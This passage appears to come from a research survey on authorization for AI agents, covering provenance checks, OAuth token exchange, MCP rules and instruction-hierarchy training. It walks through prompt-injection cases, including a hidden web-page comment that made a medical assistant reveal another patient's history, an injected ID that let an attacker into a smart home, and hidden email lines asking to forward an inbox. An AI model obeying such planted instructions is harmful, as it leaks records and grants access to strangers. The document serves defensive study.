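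5. The set of principals is known and is not empty. If a file has no recorded author, the check must refuse. An empty set is dangerous for a logical reason: "every member may do this" is true of a set with no members, so careless code would permit everything.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) illustrates how permissions can go stale. An agent prepares to release a piece of software, and someone then revokes the only approval. A check that looks only for changes to the software or its destination still passes, so the service delivers the release against its owner's policy. The paper also tests a fix in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, using an adapter that checks authority again at the moment of writing. The adapter refused 28 writes, across 23 runs, that the toolkit's normal route carried out without authority. The model could not have prevented these writes,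 however careful it was, because it had no turn between the change in authority and the write.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider accurate provenance the most contestable of the five. Suppose the outside sender writes "refund order 118 to this card", and Ava pastes the sentence into a note for later. The product records Ava as the note's author. When the assistant reads the note next week, the set contains only Ava, and the refund passes. To rule this out, the theorem requires that a document's recorded authors include everyone who wrote the material it was made from, a condition the paper calls "no-laundering". Much ordinary software doesn't meet it. Clipboards and plain-text exports drop the record of who wrote the words, and an assistant's summary of a long session can too.

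Provenance can also leave out someone who influenced the outcome, even when every author's name is right. The paper describes a message gateway controlled by an attacker. If Ava writes "refund order 118" and then "cancel that, wrong customer", the gateway can deliver the first message and drop the second. The attacker has then determined the outcome but doesn't appear in the provenance set, because Ava wrote everything that reached the model.

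A strict reading would also put the product's developers in every set, because their standing instructions and tool descriptions influence every action. This is a problem because they presumably have no permission to refund Ava's customers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in its own design by assuming that those texts are trusted. Conflux would probably need a similar exception, and each exception adds an assumption to the proof.

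### What the theorem leaves out

An assistant that refuses every request satisfies the theorem. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say that they prove only safety, and they don't claim that a product built this way would be useful.

The theorem also does not cover messages. In Conflux, a message counts as a disclosure rather than an action, so a reply to Ava falls under separate rules on who may see what, not under the intersection rule. The theorem can therefore hold even when the assistant reports a refund that never happened.

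The theorem's permissions cover kinds of action, not amounts or recipients. Ava may issue refunds, so splitting £900 into two payments of £450 still evades the approval limit. Conflux has an extension that checks an action's arguments, but catching the split would still need a rule about the running total. An attacker who already holds a permission can also use the assistant to exercise it. For example, Ben and Ava may both edit records, so Ben's text can influence an edit to the wrong customer's record.

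There is little evidence so far about how Conflux behaves in practice. It has been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and chat tasks in simulated software while attackers plant instructions in the data. Those runs were partial and used small models. They also only read data, so they don't show whether the check would stop a bad edit or payment, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. An exhaustive search of small invented systems found no violations in the ones that followed the rule. The reference model checked with automated solvers has only one principal and one action, while a company can have thousands of each.

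### Four other designs

Other checks on tool calls offer different guarantees. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, a privileged model writes a Python program of tool calls from the user's request, and a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted data such as emails. Software tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each call. If Ava asks for a refund on the order mentioned in an email, the program might read the email, extract the order number and issue the refund, but nothing in the email can add a step to the program.

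The email can still change the number. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* reports an attack of this kind on CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. The attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL followed the correct plan and let the attacker in. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL's policies prevent this kind of substitution, for example of a recipient's address. Both accounts can be right, because the outcome depends on whether a developer has written a policy requiring a trusted value for that argument. The account of the attack doesn't mention such a policy for the door.

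Fides, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels each value as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. Once the planning model has read an untrusted email, it may no longer trigger consequential actions such as payments. To delay this restriction, Fides stores untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The designers reason that a policy may accept a yes or no answer because a single bit is too little to carry an injected instruction.

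Costa and colleagues proved a secrecy property for Fides, which is that confidential content can't flow directly into places where outsiders can read it. An outsider who sees the sequence of the agent's tool calls may still infer something from it. They also mention that a trust label could be the set of people who might have written a value, with labels combined by union. This is close to the set that Conflux assembles, but they tested Fides with only two levels of trust and didn't look up anyone's permissions.

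Progent controls which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. A model writes an initial policy that allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model may propose permission for that too. Before any new policy takes effect, a solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true) checks whether it would allow any call that the old one did not. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. The set of allowed calls can therefore shrink without approval but cannot grow without it, a property Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement".

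SEAGENT, the design in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and compares it with a list of forbidden patterns. For example, information from an unvetted external tool must not reach a tool that can make a sensitive change. The paper defines escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires, so a needless refund by Ava would count even though she is permitted to make it. The paper says only an oracle could determine that minimum, so SEAGENT can't check it directly. It allows the call if no forbidden pattern matches.

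All five systems make their decision at the tool call.

| | What it tracks | Source of the rules | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | where each value came from | policies that developers write in Python | untrusted text can't change the plan, and calls obey the policies |
| Fides | trust and permitted readers of each value | labels on data and tools | consequential calls come from a trusted context, and secrets don't flow directly to outsiders |
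| Progent | tool names and arguments | a model, plus any fixed rules | permitted calls never increase without approval |
| SEAGENT | paths between agents, tools and databases | labels and a list of patterns | listed patterns trigger a block or a question to the user |
| Conflux | the authors of every input | the company's existing permissions | no escalation, if the five assumptions hold |

### What the checks cost in lost tasks

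Costa and colleagues give the clearest figures on lost work. They ran Fides on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and compared it with an ordinary agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
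| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and never against an agent with checks, excluding cases that the researchers judged the benchmark had scored wrongly or that the policy deliberately permitted. But with checks, the agent failed nearly half of the banking and Slack tasks that the ordinary agent could do.

Part of that loss came from GPT-4o, which sometimes confused variable names or read something it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from the same year, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. Current models plan much better than either, so the loss is probably smaller today. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts the same for CaMeL, whose loss it already calls comparatively modest.

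In most of the cases where Fides failed with GPT-4o, it was working as its designers intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and a prompt injection succeeds when the agent does the same thing. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on the contents of such data. A more capable model can plan a safe way to complete some of these tasks, but for others the system must either relax the policy or ask a person.

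In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, including several of the Fides researchers, put the loss under Fides and CaMeL at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it credits the protected agent only with tasks it finishes without human help, while the unprotected agent would often stop to ask for approval in a real product. They instead count how many approvals each agent would need on the tasks it completes. An agent with a basic labelling system needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than one without labels and completed as many tasks. This seems a fairer measure for products that already ask people to approve every change. However, it depends on the person approving each harmless action, and it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a harmful one.

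Progent's results look better. According to Shi and colleagues, it reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In those runs, however, the software automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore reflect how well the model wrote its policies and don't test monotonic confinement, which restrains the agent only if the approver sometimes refuses. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few of them to check.

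SEAGENT blocked every attack in its tests, and the agent it protected completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. However, its designers had written its patterns for the types of attack they then tested, and SEAGENT permits anything the patterns don't cover. The results are therefore weak evidence that it would block new types of attack.

### The customer who supplies the order number

The most serious objection to the intersection rule is that it forbids ordinary work, such as Ava's refund when a customer's email supplies the order number. In the homeowner example, the rule stops the attacker, but it would also block the homeowner's honest request that the agent take his daughter's ID from her message, unless she has permission to grant access herself.

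Buckley and Schroeder de Witt do measure wrongful refusals, but in a way that avoids this problem. They made up 351 cases, described only by who wrote what and who may do what, with no model involved. In 208 of these, someone could complete the task without escalation. When the records listed everyone who might have written a passage, the rule wrongly refused 35 of the 208. When the records listed only the actual contributors, it refused none, and the average set of people listed fell from 8.62 to 3.08. Checking only the person who made the request also completed all 208 tasks, but it let through all 48 cases they had built to be vulnerable.

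This is good evidence that precise records of authorship are worth having. It doesn't answer the objection, because the 208 include only tasks that the rule's own definition of escalation allows. That definition doesn't allow Ava's refund, so refusing it would not count as a wrongful refusal.

One way to permit the refund is to have Ava vouch for the information. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data before the planner reads it. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without any human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions overall. Endorsement removes the original author from consideration, just as pasting a stranger's sentence into her own note does, but Ava knows she is doing it and the product can record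 it. If she endorses a long email without noticing a hidden line at the bottom, she vouches for that line too. It would be safer to show her the order number and the amount and have her endorse only those.

The product could also limit what the customer can influence. A quarantined model might be able to return only one of that customer's own recent orders, so the email could at most make it pick the wrong one. Fides can accept this kind of restricted answer if its policy allows it. The intersection rule can't accept it, because a customer who chooses between two orders has still influenced the refund.

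A third possibility is to change the permissions, so that customers may request refunds on their own orders, within limits and subject to Ava's decision. Conflux includes a form of delegation in which one person grants another a specific, revocable permission, but the authors have only specified it and checked it on small models. It is switched off in the running system, and the theorem doesn't cover it. (Tokens that carry delegated permissions between services are already common in other software.)

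The objection seems right for customer support, where most of the job is acting on what outsiders write. It is weaker for actions such as changing someone's role or opening company data to staff, because few legitimate actions of that kind depend on a stranger's email, and wrongly refusing one does much less harm than wrongly allowing it. A product could reasonably apply the strict rule to those actions and use endorsement or restricted answers for refunds.

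### Who writes the policy

Each of these guarantees is relative to a policy that somebody has to write. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why writing one is harder for an assistant than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can compare the list with the code. An assistant's task isn't known until the user types it. Their example is "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The narrowest sufficient policy would let the agent open that issue, write in its comment box, and do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different policy. By then it has read text from strangers, which could influence the new policy if a model writes it. Clearing everything the agent has read would be safe, but the agent would lose information it needs.

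CaMeL and Fides rely on developers to write policies for each tool or label each source of data in advance. SEAGENT's designers had a model assign the labels, then checked them by hand. Progent has a model write a new policy for every task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete handwritten policies, which are easy to get wrong, and that a malicious tool result may lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The criticism probably concerns an earlier version, since the current one compares every update with the previous policy. This comparison can show that a new policy is wider than the old one, but not that the first policy was right. Companies can reduce this risk by writing fixed rules that override the model's. The £500 limit would be suitable as one of these rules.

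Conflux's main practical attraction is that it uses the permissions the company already has, so nobody has to write a new policy. But those permissions were meant for people who act directly. In the refund example, the outside sender's row is empty because no outsider was expected to log in and issue a refund. The company never considered whether a customer's email should be able to influence a refund, but the intersection rule treats the empty row as a decision that it shouldn't. The rule can also allow too much. If half the staff hold a permission they don't need, their documents can influence the matching action, and the rule doesn't count this as a violation.

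## How standards and product designs carry a user's permissions to the assistant

Checking a tool call requires knowing whose permissions apply, and many products lose that information as the request passes between services. Ben proves who he is when he logs in, but his request may reach the payment service under the assistant's name alone. Several standards and product designs are meant to prevent this by carrying the user's identity and permissions all the way to the database.

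### From sign-in to database

Suppose Ben asks the assistant to refund order 118, which he doesn't have permission to do. Each piece of software that handles his request has something to check.

| Step | What the software must check | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ben logs in | his password or other proof of identity | a stranger acts as Ben |
| The product passes his message on | that the user ID comes from the session record and not from the message | Ben types "this is Ava" and gets her permissions |
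| The model writes a tool call | that this user may use this tool | the assistant offers Ben functions meant for others |
| The assistant requests an access token | that it may act for Ben, and for which actions | the token permits more than Ben may do |
| The payment service receives the call | that the token is genuine, current and meant for this service, and that Ben may refund this order now | the service pays because it recognises the assistant |
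| The database runs the query | that the rows belong to Ben's company | Ben sees another company's customers |
| The result returns to the model | that Ben may read all of it | the reply tells him something confidential |

An access token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to a service to prove what it may do there. Ordinary code should obtain the token and attach it to the call. This keeps the token out of the text the model reads, so an attacker can't trick the model into revealing it.

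The payment service should reject Ben's refund if no earlier check has. The assistant's software can reject it sooner and tell Ben why, but other programs may also send refunds to the payment service without going through that check.

### Three accounts the assistant can use

Michael Scott, security chief at the data security company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that he first wants to know which identity an agent operates under. It could be a service account that all users share, the account of whoever built the assistant, or the identity of the person asking.

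A shared service account has to cover whatever any user might request, so its permissions tend to exceed each person's. Wing Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, gives an example in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. A marketing team's agent had broad access to customer data. John, a new employee with deliberately limited permissions, asked it to analyse why customers were leaving, and it returned details about specific customers that he couldn't open himself. The article doesn't name the company, so the story may be only an illustration. Wing Security also concludes that nobody had misconfigured anything, which seems too generous, because somebody gave the agent data that John couldn't see and then let him use the agent.

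Running the assistant on its builder's account causes a similar problem, and the log is more misleading. Suppose Ava sets up an assistant for her team and connects it to the payment service with her own login. Everyone who uses it now acts with her permissions, and the payment log records their actions under her name. If she becomes an administrator, the assistant immediately gains an administrator's powers, though nobody decided that it should. If she leaves and the company closes her account, the assistant stops working.

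With delegated rights, the assistant works for whoever is asking and has some or all of that person's permissions, but no others.

| Account the assistant uses | Ben asks for a refund | Ava asks for a refund | Name in the payment log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | paid | paid | the assistant |
| Ava's account, because she built it | paid | paid | Ava |
| The requesting user's delegated rights | refused | paid | the person who asked, and ideally the assistant too |

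A service account is still reasonable for work that no user started, such as a nightly comparison of refunds with bank statements, if the account can do only that work. A product can also let a tool use a powerful account if the tool's own code checks the user's permissions first.

### Whose medical record?

Quarkslab, a security company, built a small medical assistant called FailMed AI to show where that check belongs. A patient named John Doe logs in as patient 1 and asks questions about his health. The model, a version of Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, has a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's history. The tool's database connection can read every patient's history.

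At first the tool accepted any number the model supplied, so when John asked for another patient's history, he got it. Quarkslab then added an instruction that the model could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But the instruction didn't stop an indirect attack. John supplied a web page that appeared to describe a diabetes study but contained a hidden comment telling the model to retrieve and print everything about patient 2, and the assistant did so.

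Quarkslab offers two repairs, both to the tool. One compares the requested number with the user ID in the session and returns an error if they differ. The other removes the number from the tool call and fetches the record of whoever has logged in. With the tool repaired, the hidden comment no longer worked, even under the original, weaker instructions.

Removing the number is the better repair where possible, because it leaves no comparison to get wrong. Quarkslab's published code for the comparison tests a variable that the function never defines, probably because someone shortened the code for the article. The demonstration used a home-made program and one old model, so it is poor evidence of how often current models would follow such a comment. But the repair works whatever the model writes, because a tool that reads the patient's identity from the session can't return someone else's record.

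For most tasks, the session can't identify which record to act on. A doctor has many patients and Ava has many orders, so the model must specify one, and the tool must check whether this user may open or refund it. If Ava may refund both order 118 and order 181, that check won't detect that the model has confused them.

### Acting as Ava or on her behalf

FailMed AI's tool could read the session because it was part of the same program. A payment service run by another team or company usually can't, so it needs a token that identifies the user. Token exchange is a standard way to get one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it as an extension of OAuth, the usual system for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the standard as RFC 8693.

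In the refund example, the exchange would work as follows.

1. The assistant's server holds a token from Ava's login. It sends this to the authorization server, the program that issues tokens, together with a token proving its own identity.
2. It names the payment service as the target and refunds as the scope, meaning the kind of action it wants to perform.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides, under the company's policy, whether this assistant may do this for Ava.
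4. If so, it issues a new token for the payment service, preferably one that expires soon. The standard's own examples last a minute or an hour.

The new token can take two forms. With impersonation, it names only Ava, and the payment service can't distinguish the assistant from her. With delegation, it names Ava as the subject and the assistant as the actor:

```
subject:   ava@example.com
actor:     refund-assistant
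audience:  payments.example.com
scope:     refund
```

Impersonation suits older services that recognise only users. Delegation is better for an assistant because the payment service can apply a lower limit when the actor is software, and the log can name both the user and the assistant. The standard supports both methods and leaves the choice to each deployment. Ava's original token may also list who is eligible to act for her, so the authorization server can check that list in step 3.

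When one agent passes work to another, the token can list the whole chain, with the current actor outermost. But under the standard, the receiving service must base its decision only on the token's main contents, such as the subject, and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. Suppose the assistant has read-only permission and passes Ava's request to a second agent that may issue refunds. The payment service checks only Ava and the second agent, who may both issue refunds, so it pays. To prevent this, the authorization server has to narrow the permissions when it issues the second agent's token.

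The token also omits the outside sender whose email suggested the refund. Token exchange records who asked and who acted, but the intersection rule described earlier also depends on who influenced the request.

A user's permissions can change after the exchange. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Ava loses her refund permission a minute later, the payment service may keep accepting the new token until it expires, unless the service checks her current permissions or otherwise detects the change.

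Different kinds of token don't yet record the actor consistently, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF. So even if a company issues a delegated token correctly, another company's service may ignore the assistant's name.

### Token rules in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server, and the assistant's software includes an MCP client that calls it. The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is due on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* by the maintainers Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026).

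A client requesting a token must name the server the token is for. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must reject tokens intended for any other server, so a thief can't use a stolen calendar token to issue refunds. A server that calls another service must get a separate token from that service's authorization server rather than forward the one it received. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding can bypass controls such as rate limits, and that the other service may log the request under the wrong identity.

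The ban on forwarding leaves open whose permissions the separate token carries. An MCP server could verify Ben's token correctly and then call the payment service through a shared account that is allowed to issue refunds. The server would have obeyed the ban but would still be a confused deputy unless it checked Ben's permissions itself. Token exchange could keep Ben's identity attached to the call.

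Authorization is also optional in MCP, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Researchers at Fudan University found 7,973 reachable MCP servers and reported in May 2026 that 3,233 of them offered their tools without authentication, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*. Some of those, such as servers for looking up documentation, may be public on purpose. The researchers also examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. This research predates the July version of the specification, so the figures describe how people implemented earlier rules. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up.

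*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that MCP's authorization relies on a person approving access in a browser. Callers are increasingly agents that run in the cloud for a user who isn't present, or that pass narrower permissions to other agents. MCP's maintainers want a standard way for servers to recognise such agents, and a mechanism that ties each token to its holder so that a stolen copy is useless. For now, developers have to design much of this themselves.

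### The overlap of user, assistant and task

A delegated token carrying all of Ava's permissions would restrict Ben but, like the capabilities Hardy proposed, would do less to limit an outside sender. Scott argues that an agent deserves less trust than the person using it and shouldn't inherit everything that person can access. It may accomplish a task in ways nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. Many employees have permissions they never use and may have forgotten, and an assistant that inherits those permissions can try them all.

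A more careful design gives the assistant only the overlap of what the user may do, what the assistant may ever do, and what the present task needs:

Effective permission = Perm(user) ∩ Perm(assistant) ∩ Need(task)

Suppose the company allows its assistant to read, edit and refund, but never to change roles.

| Request | User may | Task needs | Assistant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava: refund order 118 | read, edit, refund | read, refund | read, refund |
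| Ava: summarise this email | read, edit, refund | read | read |
| Ben: refund order 118 | read, edit | read, refund | read |
| Administrator: let Ben issue refunds | read, edit, refund, change roles | read, change roles | read |

The user's permissions are already on record, and the company can set the assistant's in advance. The needs of the task are harder to establish, as with the GitLab comment that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss. It is safer to infer them from Ava's request alone, before a stranger's text can influence the answer. A wrong guess then leads to a refusal or an extra question, and the limits set by the user's and the assistant's permissions still apply.

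MCP uses scopes to approximate the permissions a task needs. A client should request only the scopes it needs. If a server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, the client can ask the authorization server for a wider token, which the user may have to approve. The new request should include the scopes the client asked for before, so that it doesn't lose them. Over a long session, the token can therefore accumulate permissions from tasks that have ended. A product could counter this by starting each unrelated task with a new, narrow token, but users would have to approve access more often.

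Scopes are also broad. MCP's example, "files:write", doesn't specify a file. Even when a token has the correct scope, the server has to check whether this user may change this particular record.

### Search results, memory and caches

Assistants often answer questions by searching a company's documents and adding the best passages to the model's input. To make searches fast, the product builds an index in advance, usually with an account that can read everything. If Ben asks about salaries and the search is unfiltered, the model may receive a confidential spreadsheet along with an instruction not to reveal it. That instruction is as weak a protection as the extra sentence in Quarkslab's prompt. The search software should remove everything Ben isn't allowed to open before it passes results to the model.

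If the software picks the ten best passages and then discards the eight that Ben isn't allowed to read, he gets a poor answer even when the index contains plenty of permitted material. Telling him that it withheld eight results would also reveal that the material exists. Filtering by permission before ranking avoids both problems. But the index may hold an old copy of the permissions, so the product should also check the selected documents against the current permissions.

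Filtering text by what the user is allowed to read doesn't make the remaining text safe. Ava is allowed to read an email from a stranger, so the filter lets it through to the assistant, including any instructions it contains.

A product that serves many companies must also keep their data apart. Its tools should take the company's identity from the session, as FailMed AI's repaired tool does with the patient's identity, and the database should restrict every query to that company in case a tool fails to. A separate database for each company gives stronger protection but costs more to run. The separation must also cover search indexes, logs and backups, which may contain copies of the records.

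An assistant's memory is easy to overlook because the assistant writes it. Suppose the assistant notes in Ava's session that a customer is under investigation for fraud, and later reads that note while helping Ben. The main point of the fraud file has then reached Ben even though no one shared the file with him. Notes should be private to the user by default. A note for the whole team should contain only what everyone on the team may read, and the product should record the note's sources in case one later becomes confidential.

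A cache stores an answer so that the product needn't compute it again. If the product looks up cached answers only by the wording of the question, Ben can ask for this month's largest refunds and receive the answer prepared for Ava. The lookup has to include the user or the exact permissions behind the answer, and the product should discard the cached answer when those permissions change.

MCP's security guidance applies the same reasoning to stored state, such as a shopping cart that lasts over several tool calls. The server gives the assistant an identifier for the cart, and the assistant sends it back as an ordinary argument in a later call. The server must not treat knowledge of the identifier as proof of identity, so the guidance advises storing the state under both the identifier and a user ID from the verified token. Another user who guesses the identifier or obtains a leaked one then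 can't use it to access the cart.

### Settings that need a separate human step

Under the table of overlaps, an administrator can change Ben's role herself but not through the assistant. The inconvenience is deliberate, because a wrong role change, like the one that let Ben clear his forty refunds, affects every later check. Approval limits, login requirements and logging settings need the same restriction.

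Sharing also belongs with the actions that change permissions, though it may look like ordinary editing. If Ava asks the assistant to send Ben a report, it may create a link that anyone can open, or give him access to the whole folder. A tool that checks whether a named colleague may read a file, then sends him a copy of only that file, would do what she asked without changing permissions.

The strongest design leaves these functions out of the assistant's tools and also denies the permission to the account those tools use. The assistant can still explain a setting, draft the change and open the right page. The administrator then reviews the change and makes it herself in the product's ordinary interface. If the assistant can operate her browser, it can also make the change there, so the product should ask for fresh proof of identity that the assistant can't supply, such as a touch on a security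 key.

Some companies want an assistant specifically to manage access. Wing Security's examples include an HR agent that gives new employees accounts and removes those accounts when the employees leave. These companies can use Vuppala's design, in which a separate service makes the change, if the approval is for that exact change.

### What OWASP recommends

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks that many companies use as checklists. Its list for language-model applications, revised in August 2026, ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means roughly that a system can do more than its job requires. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* includes least-privilege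 access to tools among the recommended controls. OWASP also accepts that developers can't prevent prompt injection and tells them to design systems on the assumption that it will succeed, according to the security firm Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

In December, OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents that includes "Identity & Privilege Abuse", which covers cases where leaked credentials let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's summary, recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task, with an authorization check on each action. Token exchange and the three-way overlap make a similar design possible.

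The agreement carries some weight because it comes from people who build and attack these systems, and the 2026 list also draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, by Citadelo's count. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgment and those records agree most clearly on excessive agency. They agree less on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked it first despite relatively few recorded incidents. ServiceNow's reply to Costello suggests that the number is low partly because companies don't register a vulnerability when they regard the behaviour as intended.

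A ranking of risks is good evidence of what practitioners consider sound practice, but it can't establish how much a recommended control reduces the risk. That requires comparing similar systems with and without the control. A technical standard has the same limitation. The IETF's approval of token exchange means that engineers reviewed it publicly and agreed on how it should work, but a company can follow it exactly and still issue tokens that are far too broad. A few rules don't need a trial because their effect follows from how they work. For example, a payment server that rejects calendar tokens will also reject stolen calendar tokens.

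### What the frameworks leave to developers

In *Delegation Without Trust* (31 August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi checked four popular tools for building agents against eight security requirements. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes and asked whether the agent could still exceed the permissions someone had given it. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default, while MCP's authorization rules met some.

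| Requirement | MCP's rules |
|---|---|
| Every action traces back to a person's grant | partly |
| Each handover can only narrow permissions | no |
| A stolen token is useless elsewhere | partly |
| Tokens expire quickly | yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | partly or no |
| Withdrawn permission takes effect promptly | partly or no |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | partly or no |
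| Code outside the model makes the decision | partly |

Three entries read "partly or no" because the paper's tables are inconsistent about them. Dantuluri and Sundi also used different methods for different tools. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. These methods are adequate for finding out whether a tool includes a permission check, and they cite independent work that reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of tools. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. A developer who installs one still has to add the checks, as with most web frameworks, but may not realise it.

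They also found that no existing standard meets all eight requirements alone. For example, token exchange can record who delegated to whom, but it doesn't tie a token to its holder. They combined several techniques in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the system with an ordinary unrestricted token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so the broker adds very little delay.

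The figure of 1.5 mostly reflects how small the delegated tasks were in the simulation, since the broker allowed only those tasks. A real sub-agent that handles refunds all day would need wider permissions, and an attacker could use them. This also limits the paper's claim that the broker blocks the confused deputy. By the paper's definition, the deputy is authorised to perform the action and someone misuses that authority, so a permission check can stop the misuse only when it falls outside the narrowed grant.

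Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code for others to test. They measured the broker's security and speed, but not how many legitimate tasks an agent could still finish when using it.

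## Experiments on whose instructions a model follows

Some products have no permission check outside the model, and others, like Instagram's account recovery, have a gap in theirs. In those cases, only the model can stop a stranger from getting a refund by claiming to be the finance director. Developers have trained models to give some instructions priority over others, and researchers have tested how well models act on the difference between someone who is entitled to make a request and someone who only claims to be.

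### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", an order of priority among the texts a model reads. The system message, which sets the standing rules, ranked highest, then the user's message, then anything a tool returned. They trained a model to follow the higher-ranked text when two instructions conflicted. OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the system and the user.

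*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, expresses the rule as a shrinking set of acceptable replies. B_0 contains every possible reply, and C_i contains the replies that satisfy the instructions of rank i, counting from the top.

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap; otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user. But under the formula, the model ignores only instructions that conflict with a higher-priority one. Suppose Ava asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to send the customer's record to an outside address. The assistant can do both, so the formula, read literally, allows it to send the record. Guo and colleagues clearly don't want this, since they call tool text untrusted and count obeying an injected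 instruction as a failure.

In their training method, an attacking model writes messages meant to make the model in training break a higher-ranked rule, then tests and revises them. A short program grades each reply, and reinforcement learning makes passing replies more likely. Some tasks only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Refusing these tasks counts as a failure.

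Across 16 tests, the training raised GPT-5-Mini's average from 84.1% to 94.1%. Without the tasks that only look forbidden, resistance was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the model scored 83.1% on harmless requests instead of 95.0%, so a developer who measured only wrongful access would have preferred the version that refused too much.

OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, where they made an average of 52 attempts per task. When a second copy of the model checked the replies, the attackers succeeded in 7.1%. The training helped, though the tasks were simple, such as getting the model to say a banned word.

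### How newer models score

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. In some, the user asked for something that the system message forbade. In others, a tool returned text meant to change what the assistant did for the user. The table shows how often, in per cent, selected models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

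| Model | System message against user | User against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

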